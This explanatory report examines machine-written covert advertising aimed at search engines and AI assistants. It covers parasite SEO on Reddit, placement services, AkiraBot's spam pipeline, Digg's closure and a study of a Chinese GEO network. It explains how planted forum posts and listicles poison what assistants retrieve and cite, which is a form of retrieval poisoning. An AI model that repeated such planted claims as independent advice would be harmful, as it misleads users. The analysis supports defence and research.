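# Machine-Written Search Spam on Social Platforms and the Measures Proposed Against It

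## What is machine-written search spam, and why does it appear on social platforms?

Machine-written search spam is covert advertising written by a large language model (LLM) and published to influence a search system. An LLM is a program, such as GPT, that writes text by predicting likely next words. The spam appears as posts, comments and articles on forums, social networks and self-publishing sites, and it usually looks like an ordinary member's opinion. It targets either a search engine, which may rank the page highly, or an AI assistant, which is a chatbot or search feature that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them. A comment that forty people read on a forum can reach a far larger audience if an assistant repeats it to people who ask related questions.

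Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping web content so that search engines rank it higher. Much of it is routine, such as writing clear headings and making pages load quickly, and search companies publish advice on how to do it. Google's spam policies prohibit techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. The current wording also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses.

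### How a search engine ranks pages

Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* outlines the process. The system first works out what the searcher means, so that a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds a manual that uses the word "adjust". It then looks for relevant pages, and the most basic sign of relevance is that a page's headings or body contain the words of the query. Among relevant pages, it ranks higher those that seem trustworthy, and one sign of trustworthiness is links from other prominent websites.

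Google has used links to rank pages since it launched with a system called PageRank. PageRank treats a link as a kind of vote, which counts for more when it comes from a page that many other pages link to. Google still lists a much-changed PageRank among its core ranking systems.

The host site's reputation also affects ranking. Google mostly ranks individual pages, but it also uses signals about whole sites, and its spam policies say it generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. A new article on a respected site therefore benefits from the site's reputation, even if its author did nothing to build it. Google adds that good site-wide signals do not make everything on a site rank highly.

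### How an AI assistant answers

An assistant with web search adds several steps to this. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) describe a representative design in *GEO*. One model rewrites the user's question as several simpler queries. A search engine returns ranked pages for each query, a second model summarises the pages, and a third writes a single answer with in-text citations. Google's guide for site owners calls the first step "query fan-out". For example, a question about a weedy lawn might lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Retrieving documents and then writing from them is called retrieval-augmented generation.

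In the writing step, the model may have to rely closely on the search results. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reproduces an instruction for the model to use only the supplied search results and to put a citation after every sentence. A model that follows such an instruction will still repeat any false claim it takes from those results.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, splits a page's chance of appearing in an answer into three factors:

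Pr(cited) = Pr(the assistant searches) × Pr(it retrieves the page, given a search) × Pr(it cites the page, given retrieval)

Marketers have little control over the first factor. In one configuration that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repeated trials. The second factor depends on where the text sits and whether it matches the queries, and the third on how it reads next to the other pages retrieved. A site can be cited without ranking high in ordinary search results. In another audit in the survey, 53% of the domains cited by Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries in its search results) were missing from the ordinary top ten, and 27% were missing from the top hundred.

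Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is Aggarwal and colleagues' term for shaping web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it. Marketers also call it answer engine optimisation (AEO). The original experiments rewrote a page that was already among five sources given to the model, so they tested only how the model used the page, not whether it would be retrieved. Commercial GEO has to achieve both. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a paid-content operation in China, describes the trade as two jobs: writing content that assistants favour, and persistently placing it on the platforms that each assistant reads, which is how the spam reaches social platforms.

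### Why spammers choose platforms that anyone can write on

User-generated content (UGC) is the posts, comments and articles that members of the public can publish on a platform, such as Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries, blog comments and articles on self-publishing sites. Publishing there requires at most an account. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a spammer who uses such a site needs only to post, without any influence over the search engine or the model.

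Spammers also post on social platforms because search engines already trust those sites. Publishing promotion on a trusted site to benefit from its ranking is called parasite SEO. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes the version common on Reddit, where people look for threads that already rank well and promote their product there. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce equates parasite SEO with what Google has called "site reputation abuse", and one of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about the best casinos. The two don't match exactly, because Google exempts sites designed for user content, including forums and comment sections, from that rule. Google classes spam posts on those sites separately as user-generated spam, which in effect makes the post the violation rather than the forum. It notes that site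 owners are often unaware of such posts.

Assistants often retrieve pages from UGC platforms. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to deep-research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and write a long report. UGC platforms supplied 17–23% of the web addresses that three openly available agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages often appeared for different questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. A spammer therefore doesn't need to guess how a customer will phrase a question, because text on one recurring page can reach the model for many related questions.

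Companies have a further reason not to rely on their own websites. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarises earlier audits, which found that AI search engines strongly favour third-party pages over pages that brands own. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), news media, industry portals, and social media and independent creators together accounted for about 69% of citations, against 12.9% for official company sites. These findings cover only what assistants cite and, as Martinez also cautions, don't show that planting a favourable mention causes a recommendation. Still, they give marketers a motive for astroturfing, which is paid or coordinated promotion presented as the independent opinion of ordinary people.

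Some platforms have business ties to AI assistants. Baidu, which runs a search engine and an assistant in China, also runs the self-publishing platform Baijiahao. Tang and colleagues note that Baijiahao is among the hosts that Baidu's AI overviews reference most. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit has agreements with Google and OpenAI that let its content appear in Google searches and ChatGPT responses.

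Reddit is the usual English-language example, partly because so many people add its name to their Google searches to find human opinions. But its position has weakened in 2026. The company told shareholders that visits from search engines fell "meaningfully" in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*. Reddit's chief executive blames Google's AI features, as Southern (2026) reported in *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*. If people read the answer on Google's page and stop clicking, Reddit loses visitors but a planted comment loses little of its value. A fall in ranking hurts the spammer more, and Schwartz (2026), in *Reddit Continues To Decline*, reported that Reddit was also ranking for fewer and fewer queries. Open, trusted hosts still attract spammers, so Reddit's decline probably moves some of the spam to other such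 hosts.

### Search spam before language models

Spammers were posting links in blog comments more than twenty years ago. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) gives a typical example, a comment reading "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" with a link attached. The link was meant more to raise the pharmacy's search ranking than to attract readers, since each link counted as a vote for the site. Google responded with a tag called "nofollow", which blogs could attach to links in comments so that Google gave them no credit in ranking. This removed the ranking benefit but did not block the comments, and they did not get much better. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) noted that Google had by then turned off comments on its own blog.

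Link farms produced the same votes on sites that the spammers controlled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, described one such ring in Communications of the ACM in early 2023. Its fake websites claimed that the actress Mayim Bialek sold cannabis gummies, and some were still up eleven months after she publicly denied it. Marcus argued that one bogus site might get little attention, but many that link to each other can make a search engine treat them all as more legitimate than they are. Google introduced Penguin, a system against link spam, in 2012.

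The pages needed text as well as links, and article spinning was an easy way to produce it. Software replaced words in an existing article with synonyms, creating dozens of versions that did not match word for word. Google's policies still list the practice under scraping and under "scaled content abuse", its term for producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. In 2011 Google had announced another system, Panda, to favour original, high-quality content. Google also filters near-identical pages out of its results, which gave spinners a reason to vary their copies, but crude synonym-swapping tends to produce sentences that are clearly not written by a person.

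Paying people to write search spam was expensive because every post took somebody's time. Content farms employed human writers, and advertisers paid for articles written as product reviews, buyer's guides or news items. Google counts paying for posts that contain links as link spam, along with sending someone a product in exchange for a write-up with a link. A paid poster could read a thread and answer it sensibly, which spinning software could not.

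LLMs removed most of that trade-off. They can write fluent text that fits the conversation and is worded differently each time, at almost no cost per post. Marcus predicted in the same essay that what people had written laboriously would become cheap to produce, and so more widespread. The prediction was not based on measurements, and Marcus could not tell whether a model had written any of the Bialek pages. Services soon began to sell such text openly, and 404 Media found one advertising AI replies that promote a client's product on Reddit. A post still needs an account that moderators and other users will tolerate, which is why there is a market in aged Reddit accounts.

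### Four features that define the subject

Machine-written search spam is text, written wholly or mostly by an LLM, that promotes a product, service or company while hiding the commercial interest behind it. Its publisher targets a ranking or retrieval system, and perhaps human readers as well.

Google's policy on scaled content abuse applies however the pages were made, and its guide permits AI-assisted writing that meets its standards, so machine authorship alone does not break its rules. Martinez proposes four tests to separate optimisation from manipulation: whether the rewriting preserves the facts, whether the evidence is genuine, whether the page is free of hidden commands to the model, and whether it discloses commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. None of these tests depends on machine authorship. This report includes it in the definition because it changed the economics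 of spam and because one type of defence is to try to detect it.

Machine writing is easily confused with covert promotion and automated accounts. A person can paste an LLM's text into a forum by hand, and an automated account can post advertisements that people wrote. Studies tend to capture one of these at a time. Tang and colleagues identify a network by the clients it promotes and the way its accounts post together, which works the same whether people or machines write the articles. A program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text does not identify who paid for it.

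Four cases near the edge show where the definition falls.

| Case | Machine-written? | Promotes a product? | Aimed at ranking or retrieval? | Hides a commercial interest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest review, polished with an LLM | Partly | No, it gives an opinion | No | No, there is none |
| Paid human poster | No | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Labelled bot | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the label |
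| Political bot account | Often | No | Usually not | Usually not |

A product review whose author writes in a second language and asks an LLM to fix the grammar is not machine-written search spam, because it still expresses the author's own opinion. A program that detects machine text might well flag it anyway. The case would be different if the manufacturer had sent the author a free sample on condition of a favourable post, but because of that condition, not the use of an LLM.

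The paid human poster fails only the first test. The post does the same harm to the reader, and to the assistant that retrieves it, as a machine-written one would. Any defence that relies on detecting machine text will miss it.

Whether the labelled bot's post is search spam depends on what the label discloses. A post labelled only "I am a bot" could still be search spam, because the label doesn't disclose that a mattress company pays for the bot. A label that names the sponsor takes the post outside the definition, at least on the forum. An assistant might later repeat the recommendation without the label. Martinez lists this among the risks of GEO, because sponsored content may shape an answer without the disclosure that conventional advertising requires.

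A political bot account typically argues with people in a feed. It may be automated, post machine-written text and hide who runs it, but it sells nothing and isn't trying to rank in search results. Political manipulation and search spam can overlap, though, because assistants answer political questions from the same kinds of pages that search spam targets. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and others in which around 30% of the citations in answers to political queries went to user-generated content. A campaign that planted posts among that content to change what an assistant says about a candidate would be using the supplement seller's method.

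## How is the spam written and placed?

The supplement seller's method has five steps: choose a conversation, produce text that fits it, get an account, post, and collect enough votes to keep the post visible. Companies now sell these steps as services, separately or bundled. Journalists and security researchers have documented several of these services, though much of the information about their results comes from the companies' own advertising.

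### Choosing the conversation

ReplyGuy, which 404 Media reported on in April 2024, combined nearly all five steps in one product. It was advertised as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit" and also posted on Twitter, now X. In its demonstration video, a customer enters a company name and the web address to promote. The dashboard then suggests keywords, which the software uses to find suitable Reddit communities and tweets and to determine when to reply.

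Keyword matching is an imprecise way to choose conversations. On Product Hunt, a site where developers launch new software, one user complained that ReplyGuy's suggested keywords were too broad, so its replies had appeared on posts that were "not ideal". In parasite SEO, spammers instead choose a thread that already ranks in search results. They can also start a new thread, since Redditors have found that posts can rank highly on Google within minutes.

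By 2026 the sales pitch had expanded from search engines to AI assistants. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that RedRover, a company that sells SEO and AEO, promises on its home page to help clients rank on Google, ChatGPT and Reddit. It offers "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts". 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* adds that RedRover advertises brand placements on Reddit expressly to change AI search results. RedRover offers to publish in bulk, whereas ReplyGuy demonstrated joining conversations that other people had started. Both descriptions come from advertising, and companies that sell automation have a reason to exaggerate how much of it works.

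Demand for such placements extends beyond start-ups buying from small vendors. The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI* relays a Bloomberg report that brands are astroturfing on Reddit in the hope that ChatGPT or Gemini will quote the posts as advice. Koebler describes peptide sellers doing the same in r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and self-experimentation.

### Writing text that fits

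The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* opens with a skincare forum thread in which someone asked whether anybody had tried a particular spray, of a type often used for acne. One reply admitted to not having tried it, then praised a similar spray from another brand. The reply is modest and more or less answers the question. From the wording alone, the writer could be a satisfied customer, an employee or an LLM.

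The clearest record of how software produces text like this comes from outside social networks. *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLabs, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, analyses the code and logs of a program that spammed contact forms and chat widgets on the websites of small and medium-sized businesses. The program advertised SEO services to the sites' owners. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* puts the price at about $30 a month. The messages were open sales pitches, so most were ordinary spam rather than search spam, although search engines indexed some of the earlier ones.

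AkiraBot scraped the text of each target website and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a generic outline of a sales message. The prompt described the model as a "helpful assistant that generates marketing messages" and included instructions to fill in the site's name and a keyword derived from the scraped text. The model returned a pitch that briefly described the business, which made the message look as if someone had visited the site before writing it.

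Every message had different wording, which makes the spam harder to filter than a fixed template. SentinelOne notes that earlier campaigns for the same SEO services used more consistent wording. The links were harder to vary, because each message had to send the reader to a website that the sellers controlled. SentinelOne lists 34 of these domains and calls them the easiest thing to block, even though the program rotated them.

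The January 2025 logs list more than 80,000 domains that AkiraBot had successfully spammed and about 11,000 failures. Across all the archives, which go back to September 2024, SentinelOne counted more than 420,000 targeted domains. The 80,000 and 420,000 figures come from different sets of files, so dividing one by the other does not give a success rate. A logged success means only that the message went through, not that the site's owner read it or bought anything.

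Much of the engineering went into posting the spam rather than writing it. The program made an automated browser look like an ordinary visitor's, used outside services to get past CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to stop bots), and spread its traffic over many internet addresses.

After SentinelOne shared its findings, OpenAI investigated and disabled the API key involved, which is the credential that lets a program use its models. OpenAI said that distributing its output for spam is against its policies. A provider can cut off a spammer once somebody has traced the messages to that provider, but the spammer can then switch to another provider or to a downloadable model that no provider can turn off.

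SentinelOne suspects that the people behind AkiraBot also generated some of the Trustpilot reviews of their own services, but says it is hard to be certain. The services had many five-star reviews with very similar themes, and the typical reviewer had posted only one other review, between one and five days earlier.

### Getting accounts

AkiraBot could skip the third step because contact forms accept messages from anyone, but a social platform usually requires an account. Spammers can register new accounts, buy old ones, pay a service that already has a stock of them, or pay people to post from their own.

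New accounts are cheap. Many platforms send a code to a phone number during registration, and vendors sell access to numbers that exist only to receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reported in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that the lowest prices were around 8 cents. Prices vary by platform and country. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies-Per-Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists a US number at about $0.08 for X and around $3 for WhatsApp, while Japanese numbers cost close to $5 because SIM cards there are more expensive and more regulated.

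Those prices cover only the phone check, and a new account that recommends products is easy to suspect. 404 Media quotes a YouTuber who goes by SEO Jesus, who claimed that an obviously commercial comment could stay up if it came from "an aged Reddit account with a lot of trust".

Accounts on many platforms are openly for sale. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 on offer across 11 marketplaces. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on one marketplace, Fameswap, where an earlier study had found 3,112 between 2019 and 2021. The asking prices totaled $366.7 million, or roughly $14,400 per account. Actual sales seem to be much smaller. The 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount came to $1.16 million, about $730 each, though *Chameleon Channels* cautions that many deals happen elsewhere. That average is a poor guide to what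 comment spammers pay, because Fameswap buyers are largely paying for followers, while a comment spammer doesn't need followers, just an account that moderators will leave alone.

Customers of a service like ReplyGuy do not have to use this market. The company said it sent replies from its own "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts", though customers could connect their own account if they wanted replies to come from a brand page.

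Other campaigns use people. According to Koebler, AEO firms use bots, sock puppets (accounts whose owner poses as someone else) and paid human posters on Reddit. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*, citing the technology site TechSpot, describes operators who use accounts with long posting histories and sometimes pay people to post. The large Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied also published through many accounts.

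### Posting and gathering votes

ReplyGuy's website displayed examples that included two Reddit accounts promoting a text-to-voice product and a long comment about a debt consolidation programme. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator used as examples, and it told 404 Media that it treats such posts as spam or content manipulation. An advertiser presumably shows its best results, so the bans suggest that ReplyGuy's accounts did not last long.

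The company presented each reply as an investment, since a Reddit post "will be around for a long time" for later visitors to find. A planted comment can keep reaching people through search, and now AI assistants, for as long as it stays up, while an ordinary advertisement stops working when the advertiser stops paying.

Votes make a comment more prominent in its thread and make it look as if other members agree. ReplyGuy promised that many of its replies would get "lots of upvotes". SEO Jesus, a marketer, said that upvotes drive the rankings and are "quite easy to manipulate", but this claim doesn't establish how much votes affect a thread's position on Google. Fake votes have to come from accounts, so a spammer who wants them needs more accounts than one who only posts.

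### What happened to Digg

Digg faced fake posts, comments and votes at the same time. It launched in 2004 as a site where users submitted links and voted on them, then lost most of its audience, largely to Reddit. Digg founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought the site in 2025 and opened a public beta on 14 January 2026.

Digg had expected bots. iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026) reported at launch that the site verified that activity was authentic using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that something is true without revealing the underlying information. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reported that Digg had also planned to combine several trust signals and had considered asking members of some communities to prove that they owned the product under discussion.

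In Digg's closing letter, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that the team immediately noticed SEO spammers pointing out that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". The old domain was a good host for parasite SEO because it had kept some of its standing with Google and had few genuine members left to drown out the spam. Within hours, automated accounts were arriving faster and in larger numbers than the team had expected. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough" and that the team could no longer trust the site's votes and comments.

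Digg shut the beta down and laid off much of its staff on 13 March, two months after opening. Spam was one of several causes. Mezzell wrote in a post that day that the company had not "found the right product-market fit yet", according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026), and the letter also cites users' loyalty to the communities they already had. Diggnation's *Hard Truths* (2026), an episode of Digg's podcast, describes two problems that occurred at the same time, weak usage and AI-powered SEO spam that exploited Digg's authority with Google. The two probably made each other worse, since a few thousand fake posts can swamp a quiet site more easily than a busy one, and people have little reason to move to a site full of bots.

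Digg's account is good evidence that spammers will rush to an open site with a trusted domain, but weaker evidence about LLMs. In its letter, Digg blames "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts", which describes how the accounts operated but not who or what wrote their posts. Digg doesn't say there how many of the banned accounts were promoting anything. It also doesn't say which verification methods were running, so the closure doesn't show that zero-knowledge proofs or ownership checks failed.

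Digg came back in May 2026 as a website that aggregates AI news. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it selected using their connections on X. Rose is now chief executive and has promised to add other topics. The announcement did not explain how the company is keeping bots out this time. A fixed list of sources probably gives new accounts much less to exploit than open submissions did, while removing most of what made Digg a community.

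### What a placement has to earn

Digg's bans did not stop the spam, which makes sense if a banned account costs little to replace compared with what its posts can earn. A simple model makes that comparison explicit. It is illustrative, and so are the numbers in it. A placement pays when:

s × v > c + a/m

Spam pays when sv > c + a/m, where s is the chance that a post survives, v is its value to the spammer if it does, c is the cost of the text, a is the cost of an account, and m is the number of posts an account makes before it is banned. If the text costs $0.001, an account costs $5, and each account makes 50 posts, each placement costs $0.001 + $5/50, or about $0.10, and the account makes up 99% of that. If half the posts survive, each surviving post must be worth just over $0.20 for the spammer to break even.

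If a person wrote each post for $1, a placement would cost $1.10, most of it for the writing. Using an LLM cuts the cost of a placement by a factor of eleven, to about $0.10. Cheaper models would hardly help the spammer further, because even free text would save only another tenth of a cent.

The value of a post is much harder to estimate. ReplyGuy's seller claimed on Product Hunt that every ten replies brought customers two or three sign-ups. If a sign-up were worth $1, the average reply would earn $0.20 to $0.30, two or three times the cost in the example. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that rate, but a spammer could get far fewer sign-ups and still profit. AkiraBot's operators charged $30 a month, so one month's payment from a single customer would cover the cost of nearly 300 placements.

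Each kind of defence changes a different part of the model.

| Defence | What it changes | Effect in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting machine-written text | Lowers s, and may raise c | Making the text ten times dearer raises the cost only to $0.11; halving s doubles the value that a surviving post needs |
| Watching account behaviour | Lowers m and s | Banning accounts after 5 posts instead of 50 raises the cost to $1.00 |
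| Proving that a poster is human | Raises a | Raising the price of an account from $5 to $50 raises the cost to $1.00 |
| Removing the commercial reward | Lowers v | If v falls below $0.10, posting loses money even when every post survives |

A text detector therefore does little to reduce spam by making it more expensive to write. To be effective, it has to get posts removed or accounts banned, and its false positives then cause real people to lose their posts or accounts.

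In practice the terms are not independent. A platform that bans an account may also delete its earlier posts, which lowers s as well as m. Spammers can also respond to a defence by changing the kind of account they use. If an account cost only 8 cents, the price of a phone check for X, a spammer could use it for a single post and still spend less per post than in the example with the $5 account. But fewer of those posts might survive, since platforms can treat posts from new accounts with more suspicion. Adding ten fake votes per post, from accounts that cost as much per action as the posting account, would raise the cost of a placement to about $1.10.

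Hiring people to post changes the economics of spam the most. These posters use accounts they already have and can pass a check that they are human, so raising the price of new accounts barely affects them. The main cost becomes the payment to the poster, perhaps a dollar or more per post, which the client accepts if the post is more likely to survive or is worth more when it does. To counter these posters, a platform has to remove their posts or make them worth less.

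## What does a large paid network look like?

Most of the figures on placement services come from the companies that sell them. To get independent figures, Tang and colleagues invented a company, ordered two promotional articles about it from a GEO vendor in China, and noted which accounts published them. From those accounts, they traced a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baidu's Baijiahao; and 360kuai, owned by the search company Qihoo 360. They then asked nine AI assistants the kind of question that the network's articles answer and checked where the cited pages came from.

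### How the researchers found the accounts

A placement can hide who paid for it, but it has to name the product. GEOHunter, the study's crawler, uses those names to get from one account to the next:

1. It collects the past articles of a known account, and an LLM picks out likely client names from the titles.
2. It keeps a name only if the name refers to one company or product, appears word for word in the titles, is what the article promotes, and is rare in ordinary writing. This excludes famous brands.
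3. It searches the platform for each remaining name and lists every account with that name in a title.
4. It decides which of the listed accounts belong to the network, and starts again with those.

An account counts as part of the network if it has published something since the start of 2025 and shows at least one of three signs of coordination: it promotes two or more clients, uses a title identical or very similar to that of another account promoting the same client, or posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Promoting two clients looks like the weakest sign, since a genuine reviewer could easily write about two small brands.

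The researchers stopped searching a platform once new network accounts made up less than 15% of recent results. They estimate that they found about 66% of the reachable accounts on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai, based on how often the same accounts turned up in searches for different names. The estimates exclude accounts that never put a searched name in a title.

To test the membership rule, one annotator read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the signals, and judged that 65 belonged to the network and 7 were ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts and 5 of the 7 ordinary ones. Its precision (the share of accepted accounts that belong to the network) and its recall (the share of network accounts that it accepts) are both 60/65, or 92.3%.

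This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have had 90.3% precision and perfect recall. It matters more whether the rule keeps ordinary accounts out. It rejected only two of seven, a sample that Tang and colleagues call too small to settle the question. They describe their counts as lower bounds because the crawl missed accounts, but that is right only if the rule wrongly accepted few ordinary accounts.

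### What the network sells

The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of the accounts, set aside 31 genuine news outlets, and analysed the other 1,985. They classed 466,357 of roughly 733,000 articles as placements. Most of the rest is reposted news, corporate announcements and other padding that makes an account look like a trade publication.

The six-digit total of paid placements is a rough estimate. The researchers know that somebody paid for the two ordered articles, but they inferred payment for everything else. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers relied on the format of the title for half of the total, a text classifier for about a third, and the account's history for the remainder. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the reported kappa of 0.52, which corrects for chance agreement, implies that chance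 alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

Most of the products are ordinary. Excluding nationally known brands, the network has 320 "niche clients", which sell things like bicycles, cat food, dehumidifiers and exam preparation. Consumer goods account for 36% of these clients' placements, health products for 17% and financial services for 14%. In all, 96% of the placements promote ordinary commerce, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mainly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Promoting ordinary products can still do harm, for example through bad advice about liver pills or stocks. GEO vendors also advertise through the network, where 264 accounts have published 2,628 placements for GEO services since 2025.

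The typical article is now a listicle, a list of rankings or recommendations with the client at or near the top. Its title often copies a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, which excludes accounts that mostly publish car makers' press releases, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Chinese assistants were adding web search over the same period, so vendors may have been adapting to them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

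New accounts drove most of the shift to listicles. Accounts that first appeared in 2025 published half of that year's placements, and 79% of those placements were listicles. Among 211 accounts that were busy in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%. By 2026, 63% of listicle titles used the "top 10 products" format, with varying numbers, and 51% included the year, which makes an article look current to search systems and readers.

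### Accounts with almost no followers

The median network account on Bilibili has 9 followers. One account with a news-style name had 915 placements for 44 clients but only 3 followers, and one of the assistants still cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Accounts with so few followers must depend on search engines and assistants to bring readers to their articles. This is less clear on Baijiahao, where the median network account has thousands of followers.

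Most of the Bilibili accounts seem to exist for advertising. The first article was a placement for 68% of them, and 96% published a placement within ninety days of their first article. The researchers found no account in the main group that posted ordinary content for a year before advertising. They did find 250 accounts that were registered years before their first post, which came in 2024 or later, and 69 that resumed posting after at least a year of silence, which fits the trade in aged accounts.

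The network grew mostly by adding accounts. Between 2024 and 2025, the main Bilibili group grew from 349 to 850 active accounts, while yearly placements per account only rose from 54 to 62. Many accounts post for a season or two and then stop. The crawl could only find accounts that still existed, so it probably missed older ones that Bilibili had removed, which would make the growth look steeper than it was. Across the network, 116 heavy posters, nearly all on Baijiahao, published 27.5% of the placements, though they make up under 6% of the analysed accounts.

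### Do the accounts really act together?

If many accounts write about the same brand, some will do so in the same week by coincidence, so Tang and colleagues measured how much they overlapped beyond what coincidence would produce. For each client, they calculated the share of an account's active weeks in which another account also posted about the client. An account that posted about a bicycle brand in ten different weeks, six of them weeks when another account also did, would score 60%.

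They then shifted each account's weeks along the calendar by a random amount, wrapping from the end back to the beginning. This preserves each account's posting rhythm but breaks any connection with the others. The median niche client on Bilibili scored 61.5% in the real data and 29.4% in the shuffled data. The difference was significant at the 5% level for 98 of 175 clients, compared with about nine expected by chance, and 84 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

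This test is somewhat circular, because an account could qualify for the network by posting in bursts. The researchers therefore repeated it without the accounts that had qualified only through bursts, and 101 of 174 clients still passed. The evidence is weaker on Baijiahao, where 16 of 106 clients passed after correction, and on 360kuai, where none did.

Shuffling the weeks also removes the effect of shared events, so the test would count it as coordination if a product launch or shopping festival led independent writers to cover a brand in the same week. It's much harder to explain the copied titles by shared events. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, with a median delay of 32 minutes between copies. One Baijiahao account had published 17 articles, and 16 of them had the same titles as articles on the Bilibili account that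 carried the ordered placement, with a median gap of half a minute.

In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the client, a bicycle brand, between June 2024 and September 2026, an average of about six per account. Many of the titles describe a traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

### After the television exposé

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights show demonstrated a GEO tool that got assistants to recommend a wristband that did not exist. The network's titles changed over the following months. In the main Bilibili group, ranking titles fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Most of the share that rankings lost went to other formats, such as product news. The number of accounts publishing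 placements each month did not fall.

The television broadcast may not be why vendors used fewer ranked lists. Tang and colleagues describe ranked lists as the show's exhibit, but the broadcaster's own account, in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, lists eight "expert reviews", one user review and only two rankings among the articles in the main demonstration. The median account also changed little: of 135 accounts with enough placements before and after the broadcast, 60% used fewer rankings afterwards. Clients may have wanted something different, or vendors may have been reacting to guidance on "No. 1" claims in invented product niches, which China's market regulator issued in June, as 李, 倪 and colleagues explain in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (2026).

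The bicycle campaign changed later and much faster. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 were not rankings but mostly articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the brand's "real" position. Most of the accounts behind the new titles had posted rankings for the same client in August. The change coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator condemning malicious GEO marketing, but the study has no evidence linking the two.

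The wider trade also adapted. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), found in June that the exposé had made the business better known. Vendors who used to offer to influence AI answers were now selling "source management". An employee of one vendor told the newspaper that the company places articles both on paid news sites and through self-publishing accounts, which are cheaper for large volumes. GEOHunter was built around self-publishing accounts, so it probably misses some of a vendor's output.

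### Who or what wrote the articles?

The study does not establish whether a machine wrote the placements. Its appendices describe how the researchers used LLMs to find client names, label articles and help write the paper, but they contain no test of who or what wrote the placements.

The researchers found 478 title templates that each recur in at least ten placements. The most common, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appears 751 times on 215 accounts. An LLM, article-spinning software or badly paid writers could all easily produce articles to fit such templates. Some of the accounts were already publishing listicles in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the output probably wasn't written by an LLM.

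Machine writing is for sale in the same market. In the television demonstration, software called Liqing wrote more than ten articles from made-up specifications and published some of them through accounts that the demonstrator had prepared. Somebody in a network this size very likely used similar software, but the proportion could be 10% or 90%. The extent of automated posting is also unclear. A half-minute gap between copies suggests a program that posts to several sites, though one person with two browser windows could do the same.

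The study documents coordinated promotion. It treats an unlabelled promotional article as covert advertising even if the article is accurate, because China requires that readers be able to recognise advertising. The study doesn't establish what the brands knew, since a client may have paid an agency for publicity without asking how the agency would get it.

### How much of it reaches AI assistants

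GEOProbe, the study's second tool, looks at the answers. In October 2026 the researchers put nine questions about product and service categories to nine assistants, usually three times each, and traced the cited pages to the network using three standards of proof:

- **Strict:** a network account published the page.
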